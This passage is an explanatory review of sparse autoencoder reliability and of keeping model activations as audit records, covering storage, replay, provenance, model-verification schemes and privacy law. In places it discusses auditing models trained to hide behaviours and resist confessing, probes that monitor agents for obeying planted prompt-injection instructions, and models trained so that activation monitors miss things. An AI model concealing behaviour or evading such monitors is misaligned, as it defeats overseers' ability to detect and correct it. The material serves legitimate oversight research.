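| 50 million | 47 | 29 |

These figures may be higher than they would be for two SAEs with separate random initial weights. Some of the matched features that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the two had started from the same weights.

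They also proved that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on different amounts of data from one source will eventually converge on the same features. One condition is that the best possible dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its features. The collection in which food and politeness always occur together can violate this condition. Training a TopK SAE that may use two features does not favor the separate dictionary over the merged one, and more text of the same kind would not change that.

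Part of the difference between seeds may similarly arise because each run divides the same part of the activation into different features. Ghosh and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that span roughly the same few dimensions in every run.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the correct features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs could reconstruct artificial data well without recovering the known features it was built from. The paper also found that three simple baselines did as well as fully trained SAEs on real activations.

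Heap and colleagues (2025) reported that SAEs can find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that SAEs may not capture what is specific to a model. An untrained network has learned nothing about law or cooking, but it gives each word the same starting vector every time, so words that occur together in the text leave a pattern in the activations. Some features that seem to reflect a model's knowledge may therefore reflect the structure of the text that a researcher ran through it.

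### The argument from the input distribution

These results support an argument about what anyone can learn from activations alone:

1. Training fits an SAE's dictionary to activations and to nothing else.
2. The activations come from text that somebody chose.
3. A pattern that is rare in that text gets no feature of its own.
4. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most, which also come from a collection that somebody chose.
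5. What an SAE appears to reveal about a network therefore depends on the input distribution, and nobody can interpret the network without knowing that distribution.

The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns depends on its training text and on the network's weights, because both shape the activations it is trained on. Contrast-consistent search also depends on the text it is given, since its users choose the questions.

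How rare a pattern can be and still get its own feature depends on the size of the dictionary, so premise 3 is too strong. In 2024, Anthropic researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with roughly a billion active features. They expected that finding all of a model's features this way would take far more computing power than training the model had. In practice, some patterns will always be too rare to find, but a larger dictionary or better-chosen training text can capture any particular pattern.

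A 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B illustrates premise 4. Fine-tuning a general SAE on textbooks in one subject improved its reconstruction of activations on those textbooks, but the passages that most activated each feature, and the features' apparent meanings, stayed the same. Small new SAEs, trained to reconstruct what the general one had missed, found more specialised features. One of these features responded to the associative law in college mathematics but to nothing in a sample of web text, so a researcher who looked only at the web text would have concluded that it did nothing.

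Researchers can also name features by their effects. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activated on apostrophes, and removing it lowered the model's score for "s" more than for any other next token. They still needed text for the experiment, but the model's output vocabulary is the same whatever text they use.

The evidence supports the first half of the conclusion, that an SAE's features depend on the input distribution. The second half is a much stronger claim, and it would be false if a very broad collection of text could stand in for the unknown inputs, if the model could write suitable text itself, or if the model's weights alone were enough.

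### Training on very broad text

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million features, about 64 times as many as in the Qwen study. The researchers trained it on the original GPT-4o model, using documents like those in the model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. They then applied it to chats with fine-tuned versions to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They traced this misbehavior to features that represent personas.

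An SAE trained on general documents can therefore find features that matter in chats, at least if it is large enough. But those documents resembled the model's training data, so the researchers knew a good deal about the model's inputs.

Broad training text also helps a sparse autoencoder find only the concepts that the text contains. The generic text in Anthropic's audit was broad but did not mention the fictional study of reward models. Other researchers, working on emergent misalignment, used a mixture of about 70% pretraining data and 30% chats, plus about 0.5% examples of misalignment. To add those examples, they had to know what kind of behaviour to look for, which an auditor may not know.

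### Training on text the model writes

Cho and colleagues tried to avoid outside text by giving each model only the token that marks the beginning of a text and sampling the rest from the model's own predictions. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from about 100 million tokens of this generated text. Someone who knows nothing about a model's usual inputs could do the same if they can run the model and read its activations.

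Training SAEs on a model's own writing gave mixed results. On Pythia 2.8B, two such SAEs trained with different seeds shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% for SAEs trained on collections of instructions, which the model had not been trained to handle. Ordinary text collections did better than the instructions. The Pile gave more consistent features than the models' own writing for all five models compared, although the difference was sometimes tiny. SAEs trained on the models' own writing did best in 12 of 18 classification tests, and in five of seven models they had fewer features that activated often on random strings of tokens.

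The models' writing was not varied enough. The first tokens of Gemma 2B's texts covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary. Without a prompt, a model mostly writes about common subjects, so premise 3 applies to its own text as well. Cho and colleagues also didn't test chat models, which are the ones auditors usually care about.

More varied prompts might help. The most successful tool in AuditBench had an auxiliary model write many different openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of as a chatbot. With this tool, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 58% of all runs, and in 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. These models could evidently reproduce much of what their fine-tuning documents had described. An SAE trained on such continuations might have the features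 that a generic one lacks, but the auditor could also read the continuations directly, as the agent in AuditBench did.

### Reading the weights instead

We can answer some questions from the weights that we can't answer from activations alone. For example, if one part of the next layer applies the weights (1, 0) to the activation and another part applies (0, 1), the network treats food and politeness as separate properties, even if every text in the collection has both or neither. We can name the two directions by tracing each one to the output and seeing which words it makes more probable, as in the rotation example.

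This becomes much harder in the middle of a large model. Attention scores depend on the activations, so the route information takes varies with the input. The weights determine what the model would do on every possible input, but most of those inputs are strings of tokens that nobody would write.

A unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ is 1 if a text is about food, x₂ is 1 if it is polite, and both are otherwise 0, is active only when the text is both. If food and politeness always occur together, observing the unit's activity can't show whether it detects food, politeness or the combination. The weights show that it detects the combination, but not how often the network receives one property without the other, which is needed to predict the unit's behaviour in ordinary use. If the network's inputs always combine the two, "detects food" is a good description of the unit.

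The refusal direction is an example of how studying weights and studying activations can work together. Removing this direction from every activation is mathematically equivalent to editing the weights so that they never add anything in that direction. The weights therefore contain everything needed to produce refusals, but researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

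Interpreting a language model's weights also depends on knowing which word each row of its output matrix stands for. If a network turns unlabelled measurements into an unlabelled number, its weights might show that the output rises with the first measurement and falls with the second, but not whether the measurements were temperatures or prices.

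## Keeping activations as an audit record

A company that runs a language model may need to find out, weeks later, why an agent built on it deleted a file or emailed a stranger. The company had the weights, the prompt and every activation while the model was running, but what an investigator can learn later depends on what the company kept.

A company has four main options for keeping an audit record. It can keep the text and the exact model, and recompute the activations if someone needs them. It can keep all the activations, or only those from a few layers or token positions. Or it can keep only small values, such as a probe's scores or a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code that lets the company prove later that it hasn't altered a piece of data.

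### What each record costs to store

In a model with 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 two-byte numbers, each hidden state takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes. The hidden states from all the layers take 80 × 16,384 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token. The token itself needs only about 3 bytes, because 17 bits can number a vocabulary of 128,000.

| Record | Per token | Conversation of 10,000 tokens |
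|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 20 KB |
| Text | 3 bytes | 30 KB |
| Hidden states from one layer | 16 KB | 164 MB |
| Hidden states from all layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB |

At a billion tokens a day, the text would need 3 GB of storage a day, and the full hidden states would need 1.3 million GB. Even one layer takes a lot of storage. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens of text. The compressed files took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token.

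Recording only a few positions takes much less storage. If an agent makes 50 tool calls, saving one hidden state before each takes 0.8 MB in total. But the company has to choose the layer and positions before it knows what will go wrong. In the couplet experiment, the natural language autoencoder found the planned rhyme at a line break, a position that would not be recorded if the company saved hidden states only before tool calls.

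Keeping the text also means keeping every version of the model. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, as much as one layer's hidden states for about 120 million tokens in the example. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would process that many in about three hours.

### Recomputing activations from the text

A model has to write its reply one token at a time, but it can process a finished transcript in parallel. Goodfire collected its activations this way, at 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, a 10,000-token conversation takes less than a second.

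Feeding the saved text back in is also more reliable than asking the model to write its reply again. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the server's workload, hardware and software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different outputs. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the model then generates the rest of its reply from different text. Replaying the saved tokens keeps the text the same, leaving mostly small rounding errors.

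Those errors matter mainly near a threshold. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, reran a probe on another processor at a different numerical precision, and the results changed for two of 60 cases, both borderline.

In some models, replayed activations can differ from the originals by more than rounding error. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its parts, called experts. Because each expert has limited capacity, the choice of experts can depend on other users' requests being processed at the same time. A log of one conversation doesn't contain those requests, so a replay may send some tokens through different experts unless the company also saved the original choices.

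The wrong weights or the wrong text can cause much larger errors. The company may have fine-tuned the model since the incident, or the service may have added a steering vector that the replay leaves out. A transcript of what the user saw may omit the system prompt, the tool descriptions or hidden reasoning. The model will still process the incomplete prompt and produce activations that look normal.

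Replaying the text can also miss faults in how the service chose each token. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The activations for such a reply could be correct. To find the fault, an investigator would compare each saved token with the model's choice, which also requires the sampling settings and the random seed. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the seed was shared.

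### Matching each activation to its source

An activation is hard to use without a record of where it came from. In the earlier example, (4, −2) stood for a rude restaurant review, but in the rotated copy of that network, the same numbers would stand for a very rude text that wasn't about food. An investigator therefore needs to know which model, layer, token and full prompt a vector came from.

Sinha applied this to agents that read emails, calendars and other content in which an attacker may have planted instructions. Each record shows whether the activation came from the exact text the model received or from a prompt the researcher rebuilt from saved details of the case. It also includes a hash of the prompt, a short code that changes if the prompt does. Sinha's records showed that early prompts used to capture activations had mistakenly included the tool call the model was about to make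 and information about the attack, which inflated the monitors' results.

In one experiment, a probe worked almost as well on activations from rebuilt prompts as on those from exact prompts, ranking attacked cases above clean ones 99.9% of the time compared with 100%. However, the two sets of activations came from different points in the agent's work, and the task was easy. The exact wording might matter more for a subtler question.

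Inference servers, the programs that run models for many users at once, make provenance harder to keep. They combine tokens from different requests into one table of activations and split long prompts into chunks. Suppose a server has already processed four tokens of Ana's prompt and now processes three more, together with the next token of Ben's reply. Counting positions from 0, the table might be:

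| Row | Request | Token position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana | 4 |
| 1 | Ana | 5 |
| 2 | Ana | 6 |
| 3 | Ben | 12 |

Row 0 may belong to a different user at the next step, so the logging program has to read the server's schedule at every step. To find each token's position in its sequence, the program has to add the token's place in its chunk to the number of tokens already processed. An error of one row could put one user's data in another user's file.

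*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source program that keeps activations as an audit record while running probes on a model in use. It also handles a problem with vLLM, a popular inference server. In vLLM's version of Llama-type models, each layer returns the MLP's output separately from the residual stream, and the next layer adds them. A program that saved only the first value would mislabel the MLP's output as the hidden state. Undercurrent adds the two, and Khatri checked the result against a different program that runs the same models.

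Logs can also have gaps. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long to run as the model took to write a token. When the program discarded activations that the probe could not process in time, the model kept its speed, but the probe missed about half of the activations. When the model waited for the probe, no activations were lost, but the model wrote 53% fewer tokens per second. A log should therefore record how many activations are missing, because an investigator could otherwise mistake a gap for a period without alarms.

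### Proving which model ran

Some audits are about whether the company ran the model it sold. It could save money by substituting a smaller model or by storing the weights less precisely. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose a way to detect this without revealing the model:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. This fixes the weights without disclosing them.
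2. For every request, the server saves a shortened record of the model's output scores at each choice, such as which token to write or which expert to use. It sends the customer a commitment to this record along with the reply.
3. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests. After receiving a reply, the auditor asks the company to prove how it produced it.
4. The company reruns the request on the committed model at high precision, forces the same choices and measures how far the new scores are from the saved ones. A cryptographic proof or a secure processor certifies the calculation.

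The saved record takes about 1 KB per token, a sixteenth of the space needed for one layer in the example. The company can delete it after a set period if nobody asks for a proof.

An honest server's scores differ from the reference only by small rounding errors. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probabilities differed by more than 0.1 for 0.017% of choices when the server ran the model normally, 1.7% when it used 8-bit numbers, and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter version.

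Guo and colleagues set strict thresholds so that honest companies would almost never fail. With these thresholds, testing a single request detected a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time, but detected the use of 8-bit numbers only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. The auditor can compensate for low detection rates by sending many requests. If a company cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of those, each request has a 0.1% chance of revealing the cheating, and 3,000 requests have a 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95% chance of revealing it at least once.

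Saving the scores slowed the server by 1% or less. The proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original calculation, but the company has to produce it only for the auditor's requests.

Fingerprints of activations are smaller than the activations themselves. Those in *TOPLOC* (2025) take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. Karvonen and colleagues multiply each hidden state by a random matrix that reduces it to a few numbers. A checker then replays the text on a trusted copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. The comparison detected the use of 4-bit weights from as few as two output tokens.

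A matching fingerprint shows that the model produces those activations when it processes the text, but not that the model generated the text. A dishonest company could write a reply some other way, run the model on it and save valid fingerprints. To find out whether the model generated the text, an investigator would need the check that uses the random seed.

### Are activations safer to keep than text?

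Deleting customers' conversations does not erase their content if the company keeps the activations, as the earlier results on inversion show. Although people can't read activations directly, SipIt can usually recover the exact prompt from the model's weights and one layer's hidden states at every position. A log of those hidden states is effectively a copy of the conversation that takes up more than 5,000 times as much space.

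Keeping only one vector per text reveals less, but the vector still can't be treated as anonymous, since Rep2Text and vec2text recovered many of a text's words and names from a single vector. Someone who stole only the log would find it harder to decode without the model's weights, but the weights of many models are public. Activations can also make personal traits easier to find, as Bazzani and Mossing showed with writers' age groups and native languages.

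Some of the smaller records are sensitive too. IMMACULATE's saved scores have to reproduce every choice the model made, including each token of the reply, so they need as much protection as the reply. A fingerprint of eight two-byte numbers has 128 bits, and identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17, so someone with the weights, the random matrix and a fingerprint at every position could in principle recover the text one token at a time, as SipIt does. A commitment reveals practically nothing by itself if it includes a secret random value. Without one, an attacker could test guesses at a short text until one matched the commitment.

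Undercurrent logs the probes' results and the activations' dimensions and number format, but not the activations themselves. By default, it removes the prompt text before sending results to another server, and operators can filter out other fields. Khatri still treats the results as private because they come from the user's input, and recommends telling people what the probes monitor and deleting the results once they're no longer needed. A high score from a probe for suicidal thoughts is sensitive even if nobody can recover what the person wrote. These logs protect privacy better than stored activations, but an investigator can't run a new probe on them.

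### Data protection law and record-keeping duties

European regulators have mostly addressed the embeddings in search systems. In its guidance *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD) says that vectors made from personal data are generally still personal data, because a similarity search can reveal things about the original content. The commissioner tells public bodies to prevent unauthorised access to the vectors and reconstruction of the original content from them.

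*Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), states that a company needs a legal basis to process personal data in a vector database, and that people have rights to access, correct and delete their data there. In the system it describes, the database stores the original passages next to the vectors, so the guidance is weaker evidence about vectors stored without the text.

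Whether a vector counts as personal data may also depend on who holds it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation in July. Under the draft, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. By this reasoning, hidden states could be anonymous for a storage firm that cannot decode them and personal data for the company that runs the model.

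*Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the European Commission wanted the legal concept of personal data to depend more on context, and that two EU data protection bodies objected in February. The case for treating hidden states as personal data is at least as strong as the case for embeddings, because text can be recovered from hidden states exactly. If a customer asks a company to delete a conversation, deleting only the text would leave a recoverable copy in the activations.

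Other rules require companies to keep records. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. The Act's obligations take effect in stages. The paper also says the Act points towards a need to prove which model version ran, but doesn't specify how to do so.

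Guidance on what to record mostly covers text and events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of agents log inputs, tool calls, outputs and written reasoning. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers timestamps, the model version and the stage of processing. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), reconstructing an incident requires the complete inputs. The paper suggests that developers keep full logs for a default period, and longer when an investigation requires it.

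Encryption can help reconcile these duties with deletion. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an encrypted log that makes tampering detectable. A company erases records from it by destroying the decryption key. The company has to destroy the main key for the whole period, because the keys for single events can be recalculated from it. Whether this counts as deletion under data protection law depends partly on whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

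### Questions that a log without text can answer

The smallest record that could answer each of these questions is:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Did the monitor raise an alarm before the tool call? | Scores with their times and positions |
| Does the company run the model it advertises? | Commitments, tested with the auditor's own requests |
| Would a newer probe have raised an alarm? | Activations from the right layer and position, or the full prompt and the model |
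| Was the alarm correct? | Text |
| Who gave the agent the instruction it followed? | Text and its sources |

*AERIC* (2026) shows what a log of scores might contain. At each token, the monitor uses the model's hidden states to calculate a score g for how likely harmful advice or dialogue is to follow, then smooths it:

m_t = 0.3·g_t + 0.7·m_(t−1).

If the previous smoothed score was 0.2 and the new raw score is 0.9, the new smoothed score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. An auditor could use these values to check when the score crossed the alarm threshold. But with activations from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the final score ranked a harmful response above a safe one only 71% of the time on one test set and 86% on another. Many alarms would therefore be wrong, and the auditor couldn't tell from the scores which ones.

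A score can also measure something different from what its name suggests. Sinha trained a probe to predict when an agent would obey an attacker's planted instruction, but the probe mostly learned to detect attacks. It raised an early alarm in all 141 cases where the agent then chose a tool the attacker wanted, and also in all 99 where the agent saw the instruction and didn't obey.

Retraining the probe only on attacked cases fixed much of the problem. The new probe ranked cases where the agent obeyed above those where it didn't 85% of the time, using only activations from before the tool call. To do this retraining, a company would have needed to keep the activations, not just the original scores, and a record of what the agent did so that it could label the examples.

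A simple classifier based on the words in the prompt worked just as well for this purpose, also reaching 85%. Activations were better for detecting whether an attack was present at all, scoring 100% compared with 91% for the best text classifier. Saved activations could therefore be useful when someone has removed the attacker's instruction from the saved text or the text is no longer available.

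Verbalizing the activations doesn't replace the missing text, because describing every token takes compute and the descriptions can be misleading. In one of Sinha's cases, the user had asked about a yoga class, but the natural language autoencoder described a check on a savings balance. An auditor could find out only by reading the user's request and the attacker's instruction that neither mentioned a savings balance.

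The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence, because the probe may have been poor, and developers can train models in ways that make activation monitors miss things. An investigator who has the exact prompt and the model can at least recompute the activations and try another method.
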